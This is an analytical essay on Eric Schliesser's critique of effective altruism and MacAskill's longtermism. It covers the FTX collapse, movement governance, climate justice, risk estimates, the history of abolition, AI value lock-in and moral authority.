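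Four people who knew of the conversations said that Mac Aulay and others took their concerns to three of the movement's leading figures: MacAskill; the philosopher Nick Beckstead, who later ran the FTX Future Fund; and Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy, a large grant-maker. TIME reported that at least three people cautioned MacAskill in 2018 and 2019. It also saw an email whose writer complained that he had dismissed the concerns as "rumor". Bouscal, a close friend of Mac Aulay's who spoke to her only after she had a call with MacAskill, remembered him taking Bankman-Fried's side in it. MacAskill and Beckstead declined to answer TIME's detailed questions because an investigation was under way, and Karnofsky did not respond. In his 2024 reflections, MacAskill wrote that he had heard about the dispute only after it happened and had not formed a view about who was right.

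None of the people who raised concerns told TIME that they had foreseen a fraud of this size or warned of specific crimes. Prosecutors dated the fraud from 2019, after the walkout. *Some comments on the recent FTX TIME article*, a reply by a former Alameda employee, points out that staff who left before FTX existed could not have known first-hand about its improper relationship with Alameda. In the discussion under *Quick update on leaving the board of EV*, one participant argued that rumour mills are poor at detecting fraud because clear evidence would not be a rumour.

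But people can decline to vouch for a man without suspecting him of fraud. Another participant in that discussion asked whether there had been enough for the movement to "start to downplay and disassociate", and there seems to have been. Bankman-Fried's colleagues had accused him of misleading investors and running the firm's money as a single pool, and he later did something similar at FTX with billions of dollars. In 2018 MacAskill could reasonably have seen this as a quarrel at a start-up, but that does not explain why he recommended Bankman-Fried to Musk without reservation four years later.

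The warnings are better evidence than the podcast for Schliesser's view that people around Bankman-Fried ignored signs of trouble. They also complicate his suspicion of utilitarian thinking, because most of Alameda's early staff were effective altruists, and many of them recognised the danger early and quit over it.

### Grants and "mutual backscratching"

In his second post on the book, Schliesser reminded readers that the movement had benefited from fraud. He called it "an interesting question" how far "relentless mutual backscratching" between the movement's intellectuals and Bankman-Fried had helped the fraud along, but he did not answer the question or return to it. He also suggested that longtermists might focus on helping the victims.

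The claim that the movement benefited is largely right. The Future Fund gave more than 160 million dollars to the movement's causes in less than nine months, by TIME's count. About 33 million went to organisations connected to MacAskill, including 17.9 million to Longview Philanthropy, where he sat on the advisory board, and 13.9 million to the Centre for Effective Altruism. Prosecutors alleged that Bankman-Fried used customers' money for charitable donations, among other things. FTX also earned fees, so some of the money it gave away may not have been stolen. The fund's five team members, including MacAskill and Beckstead, resigned and apologised to grantees whom the fund might never pay.

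Effective Ventures, a pair of linked charities in Britain and the United States, housed the Centre for Effective Altruism and about a dozen other projects. Zach Robinson (2023) announced in *EV updates FTX settlement and the future of EV* that the two charities had paid FTX's bankruptcy estate $26,786,503, everything they had received from FTX and its foundation in 2022. The British charity's share was $4.3 million, according to Civil Society's *Charity agrees to repay millions to failed US crypto platform’s estate* (2024).

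The movement also seems to have helped Bankman-Fried, especially at the start. People who knew Alameda told TIME that without effective altruist donors, the firm would have needed months to raise similar sums and would never have got such good terms. Bouscal said the firm had recruited staff by presenting itself as an effective altruist project. Another early employee kept quiet about Bankman-Fried's conduct, partly because Bankman-Fried's standing in the movement and closeness to MacAskill made speaking out risky for anyone who wanted to work in the movement later.

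MacAskill and Bankman-Fried went on praising and helping each other in public. On a podcast in 2022, MacAskill described himself as "remarkably aligned with Sam", and that August Bankman-Fried hosted a dinner at an expensive New York restaurant to celebrate MacAskill's book. FTX ran advertisements in which Bankman-Fried said he was in crypto to do the most good. Colin Danby, a commenter on Schliesser's FTX post, argued that MacAskill trusted Bankman-Fried partly because of this image, which charitable giving had helped to create. Táíwò and Stein think that the image attracted investors and probably distracted people from how much Bankman-Fried's account of crypto sounded like a Ponzi scheme. It is much less clear how many customers chose FTX because of the image, and professional investors had their own duty to check the accounts.

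"Backscratching" also suggests that each side knew what it was getting, but there is no sign that the movement's leaders knew about the crime. Effective Ventures hired the law firm Mintz, which conducted dozens of interviews, reviewed tens of thousands of messages and documents, and found no evidence that anyone at the charities had known about the fraud. Halperin (2023), a lawyer who worked on the investigation, noted that three of Bankman-Fried's associates had testified that only they and Bankman-Fried knew. The charities did not publish the details, citing confidentiality and legal privilege. Robinson acknowledged that knowledge of crime was not the only concern.

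The Charity Commission (2024), the regulator for England and Wales, looked more directly at the relationship between donor and recipient. It found no improper conduct by the trustees of the British charity and no evidence that they had mismanaged conflicts of interest. But two trustees had connections with the FTX Foundation, and it was not always clear which side they were acting for. The charity had no formal process for trustees to identify such conflicts. The people giving the money and those receiving it were too close, though this falls well short of corruption.

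### Crypto and existing institutions

Quiggin objected to Schliesser's use of crypto trading as an example of working within existing institutions. He wrote that, apart from the crooks and speculators, people in crypto appear to believe it will radically change those institutions. He mentioned Resistance Money, a group of philosophers who defend Bitcoin, and said they did not look like utilitarians to him. Schliesser agreed that such people existed but said his post was not about them.

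Bankman-Fried fits Schliesser's description better than Quiggin's. He made his early money by buying Bitcoin in the United States and selling it for more in Japan, which requires no opinion about the future of banking. On the podcast he talked about bringing in money from big banks and working with regulators and an established stock exchange. But he tried to buy influence in existing institutions as well as get rich within them, and prosecutors also accused him of using customers' money for illegal political donations.

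Fergus gave the movement's usual defence, which is that a person who donates to a good charity does not make political reform any less likely. He recalled that a critic had once asked the philosopher Peter Unger what would happen if Oxfam ran the world. Unger agreed that it shouldn't run the world, but pointed out that it was nowhere near doing so. This defence works for an ordinary donor, but less well for a billionaire whose fund can reshape a field of research in a few months.

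### Boards, donors and reform

Schliesser left the running of charities to others and proposed no rules for boards, conflicts of interest or the vetting of donors. A commenter, Trader Joe, came closer to a practical remedy when he wrote that published accounts checked by a credible auditor would have made some of FTX's investors hesitate.

Effective Ventures did change its rules. Robinson (2024), in *Reflections and lessons from Effective Ventures*, describes an organisation that had outgrown its management. In mid-2022 it had one in-house lawyer, who had just started, and no chief executives, so the boards made the main decisions. After FTX collapsed, the charities hired chief executives and lawyers, replaced every board member, and formalised the reporting of conflicts of interest. They also began checking the backgrounds of donors who gave more than a certain amount. New board members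 needed relatively more management experience, whereas the earlier emphasis had been on philosophy and familiarity with effective altruism. The boards also decided to shut Effective Ventures down and turn its projects into separate organisations.

These reforms deal with much of what the Charity Commission criticised, although Robinson says they were under way before it reported. It is less certain that they would have kept Bankman-Fried out. A background check can uncover new information, but several leaders already knew about the walkout at Alameda. Somebody would have had to act on what they knew and give up a great deal of money. One person who had worked closely with MacAskill told TIME that nobody would have given Bankman-Fried another chance if he had not been so rich.

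Táíwò and Stein argue that donors control philanthropy because they can always withhold their money, and that effective altruism gave the rich new tools without restraining them. They sympathize with proposals to give the people affected by a charity's work a say in how it spends its money. Schliesser does not go this far, and he doubts that donors are the reason for the movement's interest in artificial intelligence.

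Better boards would not satisfy Crary either. She thinks that large foundations shape public life with little accountability and that their tax exemptions reduce the money voters can decide how to spend. She calls the suspicions of fraud a "sideshow", and her criticism would apply even if Bankman-Fried had earned all his money honestly.

The journalist Dylan Matthews argued in *Vox* that the fault lay in an immature culture that needed to learn from older philanthropic institutions, not in billionaires' money or earning to give. Chappell largely agreed, but did not accept Matthews's claim that philosophy had too much influence. He thought the movement lacked respect for established safeguards and needed people with more experience of institutions. He wrote that replacing its thirty-year-old philosophers with equally young anticapitalists would not help.

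Robinson's account of Effective Ventures supports Chappell, at least about the charities. But inexperience alone does not explain what happened at Alameda, where young managers tried to introduce ordinary financial controls and lost to the firm's owner. And the movement still depends heavily on a few rich people. Its largest funder, Open Philanthropy, renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025 and has been looking for more donors, but most of its money has come from the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna.

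## How the criticism extends to longtermism

Apart from calling himself a critic of longtermism, Schliesser mentions it only once in the FTX post, when he writes that distant consequences have become "the opiate of several projects (including, of course, longtermism)". He doesn't explain the metaphor, but he was complaining about people who ignore the harm their philosophy may do, so he probably meant that the thought of huge benefits in the far future dulls their attention to harm nearby.

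Schliesser never argued that longtermism contributed to the fraud, and his posts on *What We Owe the Future* set FTX aside. Any further link is an inference, though the posts give it some support. In the fourth post, he quotes Singer on earning to give, then asks how much harder it must be to calculate effects in the very distant future. In the sixth, he warns of the "inductive risks" of MacAskill's project, the same term he had used against utilitarians.

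Schliesser's objections are to one book, MacAskill's *What We Owe The Future*, and other longtermists may not share its views. In a review with the same title, Piper calls MacAskill's views eccentric even within the movement he founded.

### Climate change and injustice

MacAskill asks what would happen if the world warmed by seven to ten degrees. Poor countries in the tropics would suffer severe heat and drought, and because they have done least to cause climate change, he calls this "a colossal injustice". He then returns to his main question of whether civilisation could collapse. He finds it hard to see how even this much warming could directly cause a collapse, since richer countries could adapt and temperate regions would be relatively unharmed.

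Schliesser objected that MacAskill names the injustice but doesn't discuss reparations or what the countries responsible should do for the victims. He thought the injustice had already begun, and mentioned Sri Lanka and Pakistan as places where bad government had arguably made it worse. He also called the passage "literally the only time MacAskill confronts injustice in the book". That can't be right, because the book discusses slavery at length, though it is more plausible as a claim about climate justice.

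He thought the neglect followed from the weight longtermists give to the number of future people. By that reasoning, compensating victims of past emissions will nearly always look like a poor use of money compared with reducing a risk of extinction. Compensation also depends on who caused past harm, while MacAskill is interested in what people can still improve.

MacAskill would reply that he repeatedly warns against sacrificing people alive today to an uncertain future. Schliesser acknowledged these warnings but distinguished sacrificing people's interests from undoing the harm they have suffered. A government that floods a village to build a dam sacrifices the villagers. If a later government refuses to compensate them, it sacrifices nobody, but it leaves the wrong unrepaired. MacAskill's warnings rule out building the dam but don't cover compensation.

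The distinction is awkward for MacAskill, because a strict utilitarian sees no basic moral difference between causing a harm and failing to relieve an equally bad one. If MacAskill thinks sacrificing people is especially wrong, he already accepts a moral limit that doesn't come from adding up wellbeing, and he could also accept a duty of repair without giving up longtermism. In his fourth post, Schliesser cites Itai Sher, a sympathetic reviewer, who says that MacAskill leaves some room for values other than wellbeing. So the objection shows that MacAskill has left something out. Schliesser doesn't claim much more than that, and he describes the criticism as "extrinsic" to MacAskill's own project.

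There is also the practical reply that lower emissions benefit the victims whatever the motive. Clover (2022), in *William MacAskill*, a review for a journal on justice between generations, notes that MacAskill makes decarbonisation the yardstick for all longtermist action. But MacAskill justifies it partly because survivors of a collapse would need easily accessible fossil fuels to industrialise again. Clover thinks many readers would find this absurd or at least too abstract. This justification also gives rich countries no reason to pay for the damage they have already done.

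### Correlated risks and uncertain forecasts

MacAskill says efforts to decarbonise might get stuck because international coordination breaks down, or because technology stagnates for a long time before anyone develops what is needed. He puts each risk at around one in three. Schliesser thought it odd to treat them as independent, since a breakdown that led to a world war would also wreck the prospects for decarbonisation. He concluded that several of MacAskill's figures were too optimistic, including a 1% risk from engineered pandemics.

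If the two risks are independent, the chance that both happen is 1/3 × 1/3, or 1/9. If they are perfectly correlated, so that they always happen together, the chance of both rises to 1/3, but the chance that at least one happens falls from 5/9 to 1/3. So if either is enough to stop decarbonisation, correlation makes success more likely.

Correlation doesn't change the size of either risk, so Schliesser needs a further premise to show that the figures are too low. He might say that MacAskill estimated them for a peaceful world. MacAskill cites a 23% chance of a third world war by 2050, and at that rate a war before 2100 is slightly more likely than not. Suppose the chance of war is one half and a war would make an engineered pandemic ten times as likely. If 1% is the peacetime risk, the overall risk is 5.5%. If the 1% already includes the chance of war, it needs no correction. Schliesser doesn't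 establish which MacAskill meant, and he notes that MacAskill recognised that great-power war raises other risks.

He could also say that two disasters at once are much worse than the same two a century apart. This seems right, at least when the concern is whether civilisation would collapse. A society might survive a war or a long stagnation but not both together, and correlation between them can make them up to three times as likely to coincide.

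Schliesser also doubted that such numbers mean much. His fourth post quotes a 1937 article in which John Maynard Keynes wrote that for some events, such as the price of copper in twenty years, there is "no scientific basis on which to form any calculable probability". MacAskill answers that "uncertainty cuts both ways", because a danger may also arrive sooner than people expect. Schliesser thought MacAskill treated this as permission to give confident estimates of almost anything, and cited his claim that nobody could reasonably put the chance of artificial general intelligence within fifty years below 10%. This was a poor example, because progress in AI since 2022 has made 10% look very low. But a good guess about fifty years is little evidence that anyone can forecast thousands of years ahead.

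His complaints about evidence hold up better. MacAskill wrote that a homogeneous global response to Covid-19 was responsible for millions of deaths. Schliesser found no source for the claim. He followed the nearest endnote to a blog post by the economist John Cochrane, which didn't contain the claim.

### Abolition and the neglect of institutions

The main historical example in *What We Owe the Future* is the abolition of slavery. MacAskill asks whether it was contingent, meaning that it might easily not have happened. He argues that enslaved people had resisted throughout history, so resistance can't explain why a campaign succeeded in Britain in the early nineteenth century and in no earlier slave society. He attributes the success partly to a small group of Quakers, above all Benjamin Lay, an eighteenth-century campaigner whom others considered eccentric. MacAskill calls Lay a "moral entrepreneur",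 keeps a print of him next to his monitor, and urges readers to "aspire to be weirdos like him".

Schliesser replied that MacAskill leaves out most of the people who ended slavery by force or through politics. MacAskill doesn't mention Toussaint Louverture, who led the revolution in Haiti, or John Brown or Abraham Lincoln, and Schliesser couldn't recall any mention of the American Civil War. Schliesser also thought MacAskill made opposition to slavery look too modern by leaving out the early Stoics, who arguably opposed it, and the many cultures that didn't practice it.

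MacAskill had said openly that he was telling only part of the story, and he is right that something present in every slave society can't by itself explain why slavery ended in one of them. But resistance succeeded more in some places than in others. The Haitian Revolution defeated the French and founded a state, which no earlier slave revolt had done. Changing people's minds also wasn't always enough. Parliament paid British slaveowners 20 million pounds in the 1830s, and ending slavery in the United States took a war. This matters because MacAskill also offers the abolitionists as a model for bringing about moral change, and a movement that copied Lay and ignored these other factors would have a poor idea of what it might need.

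Schliesser found the same gap in MacAskill's treatment of international politics. MacAskill is wary of world government because it could make the world too uniform, and he credits military rivalry with encouraging innovation. Two chapters earlier, he worries that a war between great powers could lead to human extinction. The two views are compatible if states can compete without fighting, but that depends heavily on the institutions that prevent war. Schliesser complained that MacAskill uses phrases such as "international cooperation" without explaining how such cooperation works, although his forecasts depend on it.

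*What We Owe to the Future, William MacAskill*, another review of the book, also disputes MacAskill's claim that longtermists' early warnings about pandemics are evidence that they are good forecasters. Governments were preparing for pandemics well before longtermism was a movement. The Clinton administration expanded military work on biological weapons in 1998, and President Bush announced a $7 billion plan for pandemics in 2005.

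Other longtermist work deals with institutions directly. In *Longtermist Institutional Reform* (2021), Tyler John and MacAskill himself proposed citizens' assemblies to consider the interests of future people, and a legislative chamber to represent them. Jacob Barrett and Andreas Schmidt went further in *Longtermist Political Philosophy* (2022), a research agenda. They argued that the case for longtermism is stronger for the design of institutions than for individual action, and asked how longtermism fits with other political values such as justice and democracy. This work answers the charge that longtermists have no interest in institutions, but it doesn't answer the criticism of the book, and Barrett and Schmidt's research questions are not yet a theory. John and MacAskill's reforms also assume a working government willing to adopt them, which the abolitionists often didn't have.

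Some critics think better institutional design would not address the main problem. *What We Owe the Past*, an essay in the journal Logos that draws on the Marxist philosophers Walter Benjamin and Theodor Adorno, argues that effective altruism reinforces class inequality. Schliesser joked that if he were a Marxist he would accuse MacAskill of bad idealism, the belief that ideas drive history by themselves. His own complaint was narrower. He welcomed moral entrepreneurs and social experiments but thought the world also needs political conflict, which is sometimes violent.

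### Value lock-in and artificial intelligence

MacAskill compares history to molten glass, which can take many shapes while it is hot but sets as it cools. He uses "value lock-in" to mean one set of values becoming entrenched for a very long time. In ancient China, rival philosophies competed during the Hundred Schools of Thought, until the culture gradually became fixed. He thinks the whole world is now in a similar period of competition, and that advanced AI could end it by preserving one set of values for millions of years.

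Schliesser pointed out that historians also call the age of the Hundred Schools the Warring States period. Many ideas could flourish then partly because no empire was strong enough to suppress them. If so, people who fear lock-in should study the institutions that prevent empires and protect diversity, but he thought MacAskill had looked to technology instead. Writing, for example, made ideas last longer, but it also greatly increased the number of ideas in circulation. Schliesser also complained that MacAskill never says how to measure whether a society is malleable, and that he elsewhere describes the present as an age of cultural homogeneity.

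MacAskill relies for his claim about AI on a 2022 paper by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, *Artificial General Intelligence and Lock-In*. Schliesser quoted a key premise of the paper, that if most of the world's economic and military powers agreed to set up an AI-run institution and gave it the power to defend itself, it could pursue its aims for at least millions of years. He took this to mean that lock-in depends on something close to world peace, which he thought it utopian to expect while climate change puts states under growing strain.

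But Schliesser treats a sufficient condition for lock-in as a necessary one. The premise is that lock-in could happen if the great powers agreed, which doesn't rule out a single state achieving it by defeating the others. MacAskill clearly has this second route in mind, since he warns of a race in which the contestants "resort to military force to stay ahead", and most of his historical examples of lock-in involve conquest. Still, Schliesser's objection shows that the premise he quotes is not enough to make lock-in likely. Anyone who expects lock-in without an agreement has to explain how one power could gain a decisive lead and keep it.

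MacAskill has since written more about how that might happen. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), he and Fin Moorhouse argued that AI could compress a century of technological progress into a decade, and that a small group might use it to seize power. This brings him closer to Schliesser's concern with empire, because the danger then depends on who controls the technology and who can stop them.

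Schliesser also asked why AI matters so much to MacAskill. Some critics attribute this interest to the values of Silicon Valley and its donors. Schliesser couldn't rule this out, but he preferred to think the interest was "model driven". He traced it to the economics of growth that MacAskill cites, especially the work of Chad Jones at Stanford.

In Jones's models, living standards rise because researchers have new ideas, and a larger population produces more researchers. If the number of researchers falls by 1% a year, all future research adds up to only 100 years' work at today's level. If new ideas also get harder to find, progress eventually stops. MacAskill compares this future to a world whose only new technologies come from Switzerland. AI could prevent this by doing the work of the missing researchers, a possibility Jones mentions.

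Schliesser described these models as a dressed-up version of the Solow-Swan model, the standard account of growth from the 1950s. That is a little misleading, because Solow and Swan took technological progress as given, whereas Jones tries to explain it. But Schliesser was right that Jones presented his result as a possibility worth exploring, "not a forecast", and that small errors in a model become large over very long periods. He also noticed that MacAskill doesn't treat the development of poor countries as especially important. This is odd, because if the world is short of researchers, one remedy is to educate people in those countries as well as the Swiss educate theirs.

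The growth models give MacAskill a reason to care about AI that doesn't depend on who funds him, but they don't rule out that money influenced the movement. Schliesser gave funding a larger role in a mid-2023 post on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's warnings about "counterfeit people". He wrote that the idea of AI causing human extinction was "much better funded" than Dennett's concern and had the support of powerful interests. He was explaining why the idea attracted so much attention, not why MacAskill believes it.

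### Authority and moral disagreement

Throughout the series Schliesser asks who gave longtermists the right to shape the future. He ends the second post by complaining that MacAskill never explains what authorises him and his "fellow self-elect" to act as "philosophical legislators". This reminded Schliesser of Parfit, although he thought Parfit much more cautious about society. He had just written about the last pages of *Reasons and Persons*, where Parfit argues that belief in God held back moral reasoning and that non-religious ethics is therefore still very young. Someone who believes this can expect philosophers to make great discoveries, though they would be making them on behalf of many people whose morality is religious.

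The obvious reply is that MacAskill is only trying to persuade people. Nobody authorised Benjamin Lay either, and no reformer can get the consent of people who don't exist yet. Schliesser accepted that MacAskill was proposing nothing "illegal or untoward". MacAskill also wants to keep the future open, which is unusual for a legislator. Schliesser quoted a passage in which he says it would be best to remove the risk of lock-in altogether, so that nobody's flawed values become permanent.

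But persuasion isn't the only way to influence the future. Lay had to convince other Quakers, whereas the FTX Future Fund's money came from convincing one man. Schliesser didn't make this comparison, but it is the most natural way to connect his objection to FTX. It would also apply to any large private foundation.

MacAskill also wants governments to act, and in the fourth post Schliesser asked how much coercion they could use in population policy. MacAskill argues that people should have more children, partly because children grow up to pay taxes and develop new ideas, but he says that governments should not ban abortion or limit contraception. Schliesser replied that this position would still let governments favour parents whose children seem likely to have desirable traits. He thought population ethics encourages "an unhealthy interest in other people's reproductive choices", and recalled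 William Petty, who applied statistics to managing populations in the seventeenth century while terrorising the Irish. A commenter called engels asked whether environmental ethics then shows an unhealthy interest in what other people consume. Private choices can affect others, so a government may have reason to influence them. The history Schliesser cited is a good reason to watch such policies closely, but he had no evidence that MacAskill supported favouring some parents over others and relied on what MacAskill left unsaid.

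In the sixth post, Schliesser gives the objection about authority a clearer basis. He starts from the political theorist Chandran Kukathas's view that the worst fate is to be unable to avoid acting against one's conscience, but he needs only the weaker claim that it is very bad to be implicated in ends one finds repugnant. He thinks many people would find some of MacAskill's ends repugnant, such as human enhancement, and that this explains much of the hostility to longtermism. MacAskill greatly admires Lay, who appealed to conscience, so Schliesser was surprised that MacAskill doesn't seem to use the word.

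MacAskill says he wants the future to be guided by values that are "open-minded, ecumenical, and morally exploratory". Schliesser points out that this ideal is contested too. Someone who believes that God has already revealed the moral truth may not want to explore, and a real pluralist has to tolerate that. Schliesser predicted that longtermists who overlook such people would meet indignation and political resistance. Utilitarians judge actions by their consequences, so even they have to take this resistance seriously.

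However, an appeal to conscience can't settle these disputes, since slaveowners could appeal to theirs too. MisterMr argued in another comment that utilitarianism is mostly an attempt to work out what our consciences should tell us, so it can't take them as they are. Schliesser's argument requires longtermists to have some account of how to treat people who will never agree with them, but it doesn't require anyone to defer to every conscience.

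MacAskill and Moorhouse took up part of this problem in their 2025 essay *Convergence and Compromise*. They doubted that people would come to agree on the right values by themselves, and considered whether groups with different values could bargain, each giving up what it cares about less. Bargaining works well between people who want different things from the future, but it is harder with people who think some things are wrong no matter what they are offered in exchange. Schliesser was worried about the consciences of this second group.
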